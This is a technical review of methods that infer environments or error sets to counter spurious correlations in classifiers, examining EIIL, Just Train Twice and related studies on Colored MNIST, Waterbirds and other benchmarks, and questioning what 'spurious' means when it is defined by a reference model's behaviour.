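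Splitting by label and splitting by mistakes violate the condition equally, but a split by label doesn't help find invariant features. Every example in an environment would have the same label, so no feature could have the same relation to the label in both environments. The derivative favours the split by mistakes because 85% of the colour model's predictions for each label are correct, so the contributions cancel again under a split by label. Creager and colleagues report that the binned version separated mistakes from correct predictions on Colored MNIST.

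### Proposition 1 on Colored MNIST

Proposition 1 in Creager and colleagues' paper is the general result mentioned earlier. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the label violates the invariance condition as much as any split can. Conversely, under that split, a model that uses only the spurious feature violates the condition as much as any model can.

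The proof measures the violation by comparing examples that have the same score. It takes the difference between the environments in the share of these examples labelled 1, then averages that difference over all scores. On Colored MNIST, 80% of red images are labelled 1 in one of the given environments and 90% in the other, a difference of 0.1. The difference for green images is also 0.1, so the average is 0.1 out of a possible 1.

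Now split the 50,000 training images by whether colour agrees with the label:

| Inferred environment | Images (about) | Colour right | Shape right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 42,500 | 100% | 75% |
| Colour disagrees with label | 7,500 | 0% | 75% |

All red images are labelled 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so their average label differs by 1, the maximum, and colour violates the condition. Shape satisfies it because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments.

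With this split, the IRMv1 penalty on the colour model is about 150 times as large as with the given environments. The penalty is hardly needed, though, because IRMv1 gives each environment's average loss the same weight, so the 7,500 images count as much as the 42,500. With that weighting, colour is right exactly half the time, and the model with the lowest loss uses only shape.

Shape is equally reliable in the two environments because Arjovsky and colleagues chose each colour after flipping the labels, and at random with respect to the digit. Images with a flipped label are therefore no more common where colour disagrees with the label than where it agrees. If the unusual colours had fallen mainly on badly written digits, shape would be less reliable in the smaller environment and would violate the condition too, which is the danger Arjovsky and colleagues warned of.

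The proposition also does not cover a reference model that uses both features. EIIL may still find a useful split in that case, as it did on Waterbirds, but it fails on Colored MNIST when label noise is so low that the reference model learns shape instead of color.

### Results on Colored MNIST

Creager and colleagues discarded the given environments, used a standard model as the reference, and trained the final model with IRMv1.

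| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRMv1, given environments | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| EIIL, binned version | 73.9% | 69.0% |
| EIIL, reference model that uses only colour | 75.9% | 68.0% |
| Standard training on grey images | 75.3% | 72.6% |

EIIL scored 2.9 points higher than IRMv1 did with the environments built into the dataset, which fits the calculation that those environments are far from the most informative ones. The margin is small, however. Accuracy varied by two to three points between runs, and Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves reported 66.9% for IRMv1. Using a reference model that relied only on colour did not improve accuracy further, so the standard model was already biased enough.

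A model can score well on this dataset's test set without learning shape. Creager and colleagues also ran Learning from Failure with its usual setting of q = 0.7, and it reached 90.0% on the test set but only 15.0% on the training set. It had learned to predict the opposite of the label that colour indicates. This works on the test images, where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, but the model still depends on colour as much as a standard one does.

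### Results on larger datasets

For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for a single epoch and used group DRO for the final model. Most minority images ended up in the same inferred environment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with standard training to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Reference models trained for longer gave worse results.

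The 60.3% for standard training is well below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues report because the two teams trained their models differently. Liu and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy, while Creager and colleagues took their settings from Sagawa and colleagues and trained for 300 epochs without stopping early. EIIL's 78.7% is therefore not directly comparable with the result for Just Train Twice. EIIL closes about three quarters of the gap between standard training and the 84.6% for group DRO in its own paper, the same share as Just Train Twice.

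Creager and colleagues tested the split and the penalty separately on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the data so that race and sex together predicted income 94% of the time in training, and reversed the pattern in the test set. EIIL reached 79.8% accuracy on the test set. Without the penalty, but with the two inferred environments still weighted equally, it reached 69.2%. With the penalty but random environments, it reached 17.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding the smaller environment and giving it more weight, much as Just Train Twice does with its error set. These numbers are optimistic because the team used test accuracy to choose the settings for every method.

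On CivilComments, which has about 269,000 training comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with group labels. Creager and colleagues split the comments directly by the reference model's mistakes and chose that model's settings by the final worst-group accuracy on validation data. The chosen reference model gave every comment the same label, so its mistakes were all the comments with the other label, and the two inferred environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. The split contained no information about which demographic groups a comment mentions, and the gain came from using group DRO to keep the model accurate on both classes.

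## What definition of "spurious" do these methods imply?

EIIL doesn't check what its reference model relies on. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues ended up using one that made its predictions without using the comments. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure don't check either, and newer methods work the same way. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains a deliberately biased model, then labels a training image bias-aligned if the model classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a network on CelebA for one epoch and uses its predictions as the labels for the spurious feature, so all portraits with the same prediction get the same label, regardless of who is in them.

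Written out, these procedures commit to the following definition:

Under these methods, a feature z is spurious for predicting y if a reference model f_ref relies on z to predict y. The definition is relative to the dataset D, architecture A, loss ℓ and training length T used to train f_ref.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for whether a model predicts "through z". Let x(z) be the input as it would have been if the feature had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f does not depend on the feature if f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for any two values z and z′. If moving a landbird from a forest to a lake often changes the reference model's prediction, then the model predicts through the background. In the paper, an analyst first decides which feature shouldn't matter and then checks whether the model passes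 the test. Under the implied definition, however, a feature is spurious because the reference model fails the test.

This definition depends only on the training set and the training recipe, not on whether z affects the label, whether the designers want the model to use z, or whether z will still predict the label in other data. Such knowledge usually affects the result only through settings like T, which Liu and colleagues chose using validation data with group labels.

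Researchers who use these methods would probably say they are assuming that a weak model picks up the spurious features, not defining "spurious" that way. But that assumption can only be true or false if "spurious" has a meaning independent of the reference model. If it just means "used by the reference model", the reference model can never pick the wrong feature. The experiments in the previous sections rely on a separate meaning, since worst-group accuracy depends on groups that people defined. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes that the term often appears without a formal definition.

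### Comparison with explicit definitions

Sagawa and colleagues use prior knowledge to choose a spurious feature that correlates with the label, such as the background, and annotate every example with it. An experiment by Nam and colleagues shows how this choice can disagree with the implied definition. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of the images show the digit in its usual colour, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. The two tasks have equivalent labels for 99% of the images, and both networks relied heavily on colour. On the test images, the first network was right only about half the time and the second almost always. The annotated spurious feature is colour in the first task and digit shape in the second. Under the implied definition, colour is spurious in both tasks, even though the second network is supposed to use it.

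In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. In image classification, a feature is non-causal if changing it would not change the true label. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) describes a non-causal feature that is hard to learn. The task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and the corner of each image contains a composite number if the digit is even and a prime if it is odd. The corner number has no effect on whether the digit is even, but a network will learn the digits long before it learns to recognise primes. The paper also reports an experiment in which each image stacked two pictures. The lower one, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the upper one, an airplane or a car, predicted the label perfectly. ResNet-18, a standard image network, still scored 98.95% when the upper picture was blanked out. When the upper picture was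 instead a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to learn than clothing, blanking it out reduced the score to 50.75%, no better than guessing. The upper picture is non-causal in both datasets, but only the handwritten digit is spurious under the definition these methods imply.

For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In their example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is (X₁ + σ²X₂) / (1 + σ²). Its weights change with σ², which differs between environments, but the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in every environment. With σ² = 10, one of their training values, the weights are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂. A standard model then relies mainly on X₂, so both definitions call X₂ spurious.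 But if σ² were around 0.1, the model would rely mainly on X₁, and the implied definition would call X₁ spurious even though it is causal and invariant. The definitions can also disagree about a feature whose relation to the label is constant. If 90% of cow pictures showed pasture in every country sampled, comparing countries would not reveal pasture as spurious, but a reference model might well use it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments differ too little.

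### How the verdict depends on the reference model

The same feature can be spurious for one network and not for another. In an example from Murali and colleagues, images of even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner, and images of odd digits have one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can learn to predict the label from the patch's position, but a Deep Sets network cannot, because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines the results without regard to position.

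Which features a network relies on depends on its depth as well as its design. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained networks on artificial data with two features, one that indicated the label correctly 90% of the time and another that was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Deeper networks relied more on the stronger, less reliable feature. In related experiments, networks with nonlinear units relied on the stronger feature more than linear ones did.

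Pretraining should matter for a similar reason. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive features typically relied more on the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Pretraining changes which features are easy to decode at the start. A network pretrained on labelled bird photographs might therefore use the bird from the first epoch, and these methods would then treat the bird as spurious.

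The number of training epochs also affects which features count as spurious. After one epoch on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' standard model seemed to use almost only the background. Once it had fitted the training set, the bird clearly contributed to its predictions too, so with a reference model trained for that long, the bird would count as spurious along with the background. Stopping early is meant to prevent this, but *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks do not always learn spurious and core features in separate phases. For some datasets, there may be no number of epochs T at which the reference model uses only the unwanted feature.

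Under the definition these methods imply, a feature that the reference model never uses is not spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) avoids this by using two terms. A correlation is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, and it becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. One of the survey's examples is a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. If the reference model uses only the background, the signature is not spurious under the implied definition. But the signature still predicts the label after reweighting has made the background useless, so the second model may start using it.

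### Malignant and benign bias

The argument for judging features by whether a model uses them is that unused features do no harm. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on biased data makes a model do worse on unbiased test data than training on unbiased data does, and benign otherwise. On Colored MNIST, training on biased data lowered accuracy at naming digits from 96.41% to 50.34%, so colour is a malignant bias in that task. Accuracy at naming colours fell only from 100.0% to 99.97%, so digit shape is benign.

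Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry in small photographs where each kind of object usually appeared with its own kind of visual distortion. Training on biased data lowered accuracy at recognising the object from 80.00% to 22.72%, but lowered accuracy at recognising the distortion only from 99.62% to 98.34%. They conclude that a bias is malignant only if it is easier to learn than the target.

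Murali and colleagues make a similar distinction between harmful and benign spurious features, and apply it to a medical case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. A network trained on such X-rays separated sick from healthy patients with a score of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The drains caused this gap only because the network relied on them. Any large dataset contains many accidental correlations, and looking only at those a network has learned avoids having to list the rest.

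Nam and colleagues start with a target attribute and a different, unwanted one, then ask whether the unwanted one does harm. Murali and colleagues also define spurious features first, as those that correlate with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Both find that unwanted features do harm only when a model uses them, which is a good reason to ignore features that no model uses. But the methods also assume the converse, that the features the reference model uses are unwanted, and the colour-naming task is a counterexample.

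A model can also be partly right to rely on a feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without a given label would produce that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it.

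In natural language inference, the word "not" is often necessary for determining the label but rarely sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a first sentence that describes a sum compounding over time, and a reader couldn't tell without the "not". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears makes errors because it ignores the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Negation is also the annotated spurious feature in MultiNLI, so human annotation, too, can treat a necessary feature as spurious.

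When the two features in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data are correlated within each class, some reliance on the less reliable one is justified, because even the best possible classifier uses it to some extent. They therefore count only reliance beyond the best classifier's as bias. The implied definition has no such baseline.

### How researchers decide what is spurious

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that few used the causal definition. Most judged a correlation by its practical effects, in one or more of four ways that Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames.

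| Frame | A model should use correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| (Causal definition) | are causal | 12 (4%) |

They also point out that a non-causal correlation can be useful. The brightness of the night and the height of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other fairly well, although neither causes the other.

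All four frames compare what the model uses with something outside it, such as the task, other data, possible harms or human behaviour. The implied definition makes no such comparison. It is closest to the relevance frame, in which, according to Bell and Wang, researchers call a correlation spurious when the features relevant to the model differ from those relevant to the developer. The reference model shows which features are relevant to the model, and the methods assume that the developer wants different ones. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers expect. The implied definition also makes spuriousness depend on more than the data, but it replaces developers' expectations with the outcome of a training run.

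Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) state the assumption in their title, *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, and report where it seems to fail. When 20% of the training images in Colored MNIST had an unusual colour, standard training reached 94.9% accuracy on unbiased test data and Learning from Failure reached 70.2%. When only 0.5% did, standard training reached 43.7% and Learning from Failure 60.4%. The researchers infer that the assumption probably does not hold for training sets with more unusual colours, and call for a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

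Two measures are candidates for such a definition. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a mathematical approximation of training that breaks a network's output into components. The error in component i shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate, so the network learns components with larger λᵢ faster. Murali and colleagues instead count how many layers a network needs before its classification of an image settles.

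Neither measure shows whether an easy feature is the wanted one. Murali and colleagues use theirs only as a warning sign. They are suspicious when a network reaches a diagnosis within its first few layers, because the task is hard even for radiologists, so they then check which part of the X-ray the network used.

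## Do networks learn spurious features first?

The methods described so far assume that, for some period of training, the network uses the spurious feature and little else. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) point out in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that Just Train Twice relies on this assumption and that theory had not yet justified it. The experimental evidence is older, and most of it supports the assumption under particular conditions.

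### Swapping the target and the cue

Nam and colleagues ran the most direct test, the experiment behind the distinction between malignant and benign bias, by swapping the target and the misleading cue. The target and the cue had their usual pairing in 99% of the images in the biased training sets and were unrelated in the test images. The table gives the full results, including those for a second set of distorted photographs (Corrupted CIFAR-10).

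| Images | Target | Misleading cue | Unbiased training | Biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | object | distortion | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set | distortion | object | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | object | distortion | 79.7% | 21.1% |
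| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | distortion | object | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Digit and colour are equally correlated whether the network is trained to predict the digit or the colour. The correlation therefore can't explain why the damage is so much greater for one task than for the other, and something about the features must explain it.

Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss separately for majority and minority images. When colour was the misleading cue, the majority loss quickly fell to almost zero. The minority loss first rose, meaning the network became worse at these images than it had been before training, and began to fall only once the majority loss was near zero. When the roles were reversed, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same order for coloured digits: colour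 takes hold rapidly at the start, and the digit becomes dominant only later.

Nam and colleagues explain the harm by how easily networks learn a feature, but they had no separate measure of ease. They called colour easier because networks trained on biased data came to rely on it, and ease was supposed to explain that reliance.

### Measuring difficulty by layer

Murali and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring how hard each feature is on its own. Their measure is called prediction depth. At each layer of the network, they find the 29 training images whose internal representations are closest to that of a given image, and take a vote among their labels. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the result of the vote no longer changes. An image with a depth of 1 is easy for that network, and the average depth over a dataset measures the difficulty of the task.

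They applied this measure to the stacked pictures described earlier. The spurious upper picture always matched the label in training, so only its difficulty varied. The last column shows how well a ResNet-18 did when they blanked out the upper picture.

| Upper picture (spurious) | Lower picture (core) | Depth, upper | Depth, lower | Accuracy without upper picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane or car | Coat or dress | 6.8 | 3.9 | 98.95% |
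| Handwritten digit | Coat or dress | 2.2 | 3.9 | 50.75% |
| Airplane or car | Japanese character | 6.8 | 5.0 | 98.3% |
| Handwritten digit | Japanese character | 2.2 | 5.0 | 50.5% |
| Airplane or car | Handwritten digit | 6.8 | 2.2 | 99.5% |
| Japanese character with white patch | Handwritten digit | 1.1 | 2.2 | 68.8% |

The network ignored the upper picture whenever it was the harder one, even though that picture predicted the label perfectly. In two of the three cases where the upper picture was easier, the network relied on it completely and could only guess the label without it.

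The exception is the last row, where accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs. Murali and colleagues found that different random starting points led the network to different features, which they attribute to the small gap in depth. If that is right, a reference model won't reliably pick the easier of two features when they are almost equally easy.

The measurement has a small weakness. The depths appear to come from VGG16, while the accuracies come from ResNet-18, and a feature can be easy for one network and hard for another.

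The stacked pictures show what a network relies on at the end of training, but little about when it started relying on it. To study the timing, Murali and colleagues used more realistic images. They assembled a pneumonia dataset in which most X-rays of sick patients came from one collection and most X-rays of healthy patients from another. By the second epoch, a DenseNet-121 was reaching its prediction within its first few layers for a large share of the images. Heat maps showed that those layers were responding to areas outside the lungs. The same peak in early-layer predictions appeared by the second epoch in all their datasets with a known spurious feature.

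They also checked that the peak depends on the correlation. A network trained on photographs of cows and birds, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the birds on water, reached 97.2% accuracy in training but 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed. After they balanced the backgrounds in the training set, the depths shifted towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%.

The results on collapsed-lung X-rays are less clear. After one epoch, the distribution of depths already had three peaks, at layers 4, 40 and 88. Murali and colleagues link the first two to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. Those peaks barely changed afterwards, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. Since that peak was present after the first epoch, the network was already using more than the easy features. Learning spurious features earlier may therefore not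 be enough for a method that collects the network's mistakes.

### A threshold for which feature comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious feature to come first in a simplified model. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. Three numbers describe the data:

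- α is the share of training examples in which a equals y, so it is the majority groups' share of the data. For Waterbirds it is 0.95.
- β^c is the strength of the core feature. It measures how far training on one example moves the network's output on another through that feature.
- β^s is the strength of the spurious feature, defined in the same way.

At the start of training the network is undecided, and every example pulls its output towards that example's label with a force of ½. The core feature always agrees with the label in this model, so all the pulls through it add up. Through the spurious feature, the majority pulls one way and the minority pulls the other. What remains is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. The initial speeds are therefore

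core part: β^c / 2

spurious part: β^s(2α − 1) / 2

and the network learns the spurious part faster if

β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

For a majority example, the two parts push the output in the same direction. For a minority example, they oppose each other, and the output moves away from the correct label whenever the spurious part is faster. The example's loss then rises above log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a 50/50 guess. Nam and colleagues saw the same initial rise in loss on their minority images.

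Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1. The table gives one case in which the network learns the spurious feature first and two in which it doesn't.

| Strength β^s | Majority share α | β^s(2α − 1) | Faster feature | Initial speed towards the correct label, minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | spurious | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.8 | core | +0.1 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.945 | core | +0.03 |

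The second row has the same features as the first, but the spurious one fails more often. A spurious feature twice as strong as the core one is learned first only if it agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. In the third row, the spurious feature fails as often as in the first but is weaker. In Waterbirds, where the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, it has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird to be learned first. If it were weaker than the bird, it would not be learned first however well it correlated with the label.

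Fazla and Hashemi leave the two strengths as unknowns, so their theorem doesn't establish whether backgrounds are stronger than birds. It replaces the question of which feature is learned first with the question of which is stronger, which may be easier to test. The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network in which separate parts handle the two features, and it holds only for an initial period of unspecified length.

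The paper's experimental check is not quite right either. Fazla and Hashemi trained a linear model on inputs made of the two numbers β^c·y and β^s·a, and report that its behaviour changed where the condition predicts. But by the theorem's definition of strength, the strengths in that set-up are the squares of those numbers, so the boundary should lie elsewhere.

A second version of the theorem lets the strengths differ from image to image, which matters more for error sets. With the values in the first row of the table, a waterbird on land whose background has a strength of only 0.5 has a spurious pull of 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. This is less than the core pull of 1, so the image's loss falls from the start. The reference model may never get this image wrong, even though it belongs to a minority group and the network as a whole is learning the background first.

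### How long the lead lasts

Learning spurious features first is only useful if there is enough time to stop training before the network learns the other features. LaBonte and Muthukumar study this in a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. The third bit is spurious and matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining bits are noise.

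The third bit correlates with the label by itself, so the network's weight on it starts growing from the first steps. The initial gradient for the core feature is smaller by a factor of about √d, because the network has to combine two bits to use it. Both features then grow exponentially, but the spurious one starts larger. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they produce almost no gradient, which leaves little signal for learning the core feature.

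LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is small enough, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. For larger λ, the network in their simulations learns the core feature later in training but also keeps the spurious one.

They derive how quickly the core feature catches up in an idealised version with a single neuron. Its growth rate is

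R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

This value is 0.28 with 5% minority examples and 0.053 with 0.5%, so the spurious feature stays ahead more than five times as long with 0.5%.

This helps explain a result that the threshold does not. On Nam and colleagues' Colored MNIST, the accuracy of standard training more than halved as the majority share rose from 95% to 99.5%. Over that range, 2α − 1 rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, so the speed at which the network initially learns colour hardly changes. But the number of images from which it could later learn the digit falls tenfold. LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula is for a much simpler problem, but it is qualitatively consistent with this result.

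A spurious feature can even help when its correlation with the label is weak. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts, and varied how often each shape appeared in its own part of the image. Weak correlations improved accuracy on test images where position was unrelated to shape, while strong ones pushed accuracy towards chance. Position was the same cue throughout, so how easy it was to learn cannot alone explain whether it did harm.

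This suggests that the reference model's errors are useful to Just Train Twice only during a limited period of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that their first phase sets a minimum training time for the reference model, since its mistakes before then may have little to do with the minority groups. The useful period ends when the core feature catches up with the spurious one. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that an intermediate number of epochs worked best on Waterbirds.

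### Easy, early and predictive

Papers on this subject often conflate three properties of a feature. A feature is predictive if it usually indicates the right label in the training data. It is easy if the network can extract it readily, for example because it requires few layers or has a strong signal. It is early if the network's predictions follow it before they follow other features. Hermann and colleagues distinguish the first two as "predictivity" and "availability", where availability covers whatever makes a model use a feature more than statistics alone would warrant.

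In Fazla and Hashemi's model, the spurious part's learning speed is its strength multiplied by a measure of how well it predicts the label, so earliness is the product of ease and predictiveness. An easy feature unrelated to the label has α = 0.5 and an initial speed of zero.

The two versions of Colored MNIST differ in whether colour or shape better predicts the label. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. Extending the same calculation to a core feature that is sometimes wrong gives multipliers of 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour. Networks would therefore learn colour first even if it were no easier to learn than shape, because it is the better predictor. In Nam and colleagues' version, the digit always gives the right label and colour gives it at most 99.5% of the time, so networks would learn colour first only if it were easier. Success on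 the first dataset is therefore weaker evidence that networks prefer easy features, although papers use both as evidence for this.

| Study | Ease | Earliness | Predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, swap | inferred from the harm done | measured by loss curves | fixed at 99% |
| Murali and colleagues, stacked pictures | measured in layers | not measured | fixed at 100% |
| Murali and colleagues, X-rays | measured in layers | measured by epoch | not varied |
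| Hermann and colleagues | set by the experimenters | not tracked | set by the experimenters |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | not varied | not measured | varied |
| Fazla and Hashemi, theorem | set as β^c and β^s | derived | set as α |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | fixed, one bit against two | derived and simulated | set as λ |

The methods need networks to learn spurious features early, and they need that early advantage to last. Studies that measure only how easily a feature is learned, or only what the finished network relies on, support the methods indirectly. None of the studies in the table varies how predictive a feature is in real photographs while also measuring the other two properties.

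### Pretrained networks

Pretraining could help a network learn the core feature earlier, but the tests so far suggest that it can still learn the background first. Fazla and Hashemi took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they tested it on images of landbirds on land, showing it the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. Its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds.

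*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examines which layers of fine-tuned vision models pick up spurious features. Earlier blocks of layers usually contribute more to encoding the spurious feature, and later blocks usually contribute more to losing the core feature, but no single layer accounts for either. These results fit Murali and colleagues' account, but only as a tendency.

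Lim and colleagues measured ease and predictiveness separately in a pretrained ResNet-18. They measured ease by how closely a set of labels lines up with the directions in which the network learns fastest. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" based on how the trained network classified most test images in each group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels were slightly less predictive in training but easier to learn.

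This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The shortcut labels came from the network's own predictions, so the result shows that what the network learned was easy for it, not necessarily that the background was easy. On Waterbirds, the average difference in ease after 1,000 updates was 0.015, with a reported variation of 0.045 between runs, although the paper describes the direction as consistent. Lim and colleagues also prove that, in linear networks, features shared by more examples are easier by this measure, so the measure doesn't fully separate ease from frequency.

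On Waterbirds, the shortcut labels only partly matched the background. The trained network called 53% of waterbirds on land "landbird", but it correctly classified 76% of landbirds on water. The results were similar for photographs of cats and dogs in which most cats were dark and most dogs were pale. The network mistook 77% of pale cats for dogs but classified 94% of dogs correctly, whatever their colour. Although pale cats and dark dogs are both minority groups, the network's mistakes on these test images would have picked out only the cats.

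## What happens when the core feature is as easy as the spurious one, or easier?

Creager and colleagues looked for where EIIL stops working. They varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST, which is usually 25%, while colour still agreed with the label 85% of the time. With 5% wrong labels, shape agrees with the label 95% of the time, so it is a better predictor than colour. With 15% wrong labels, the two features predict the label equally well.

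| Wrong labels | How EIIL does on the test set |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | As well as IRMv1 with the given environments, or better |
| 10% to 20% | Worse than IRMv1 but better than standard training |
| Less than 10% | Fails, while standard training does well |

This experiment varies how predictive shape is, not how easy it is to learn. But both affect which feature EIIL's reference model uses, and EIIL depends on that.

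The failure in the last row follows from the way EIIL splits the data. With 5% wrong labels, it goes roughly like this:

1. Standard training produces a reference model that relies on shape.
2. The model is right on about 47,500 of the 50,000 training images. The other 2,500 are the ones with wrong labels.
3. EIIL puts the correct predictions in one environment and the mistakes in the other. Shape now agrees with the label always in the first environment and never in the second.
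4. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, because the dataset's makers chose the colours after changing the labels.
5. Invariant learning therefore favours colour.

In the test set, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so EIIL would replace a model that is about 95% accurate with one that is about 10% accurate. Every step works as it does with 25% wrong labels, except that shape and colour have swapped roles.

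The middle row is less clear-cut. With 12% wrong labels, shape is right 88% of the time, so a network that relied on the most predictive feature would use shape and do well. EIIL still beat standard training in this range, which suggests that standard networks kept using colour even when it was slightly less predictive than shape, presumably because colour is easier to learn.

To check that the reference model was the cause, Creager and colleagues replaced it with a hand-coded one that predicts from colour alone. EIIL then did well at every level of label noise, so the rest of the method evidently works with an easy core feature if the reference model is right. But writing that reference model requires already knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

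"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL) also tests how much a reference model has to rely on the spurious feature for the method to work. It uses a version of the regression problem in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so X₂ is the spurious feature. With a standard model as the reference, EIIL's weights on X₁ had a squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.67 for invariant learning with the given environments. With hand-built reference models, ranging from one that used only X₁ to one that used only X₂, EIIL found useful environments only when the reference model relied mostly on X₂.

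### Parity and staircase functions

In Colored MNIST, one feature is clearly easier to learn than the other at either end of the noise range. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel study the case where the core feature is only a little harder than the spurious one. They replace images with strings of bits, each +1 or −1, to control the difficulty of both features. One set of bits determines the core feature, which always equals the label. A second set determines the spurious feature, and the remaining bits are noise.

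The two features agree in a share λ of the training examples. At λ = 0.5 they are unrelated, and at λ = 0.9 the minority groups make up 10% of the data. (LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for the minority share instead.)

A parity function of degree d multiplies d bits together. The result is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. Someone who knows all but one of the bits can still only guess the result.

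A staircase function of degree d adds up a series of products and takes the sign of the total, counting zero as positive:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d

With three bits, the result equals x₁ except when x₂ is −1 and x₃ is +1. So x₁ alone is right 75% of the time, and a network can improve on that by using the other bits. With a parity of three bits, x₁ alone is right 50% of the time.

Knowing only some of the bits reveals nothing about their parity, so a network's initial progress depends heavily on the parity's degree, which is the number of bits it combines. Qiu and colleagues used a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10, with λ = 0.9. At the start of training, the gradient towards a parity shrinks exponentially as its degree rises, so the network learned the spurious feature almost completely before it made any progress on the core feature. They also calculated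 that once a network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient for the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. At λ = 0.9 that is 36%, which prolongs the period in which the network uses only the spurious feature.

With staircases, the network learned both features at the same time. The spurious staircase had degree 7 and the core one degree 14, again with λ = 0.9. Despite the difference in degree, their first steps are almost equally useful to a network that has just started training. The first bit of the spurious feature agrees with the label 62.5% of the time, and the first bit of the core feature agrees 60.5% of the time.

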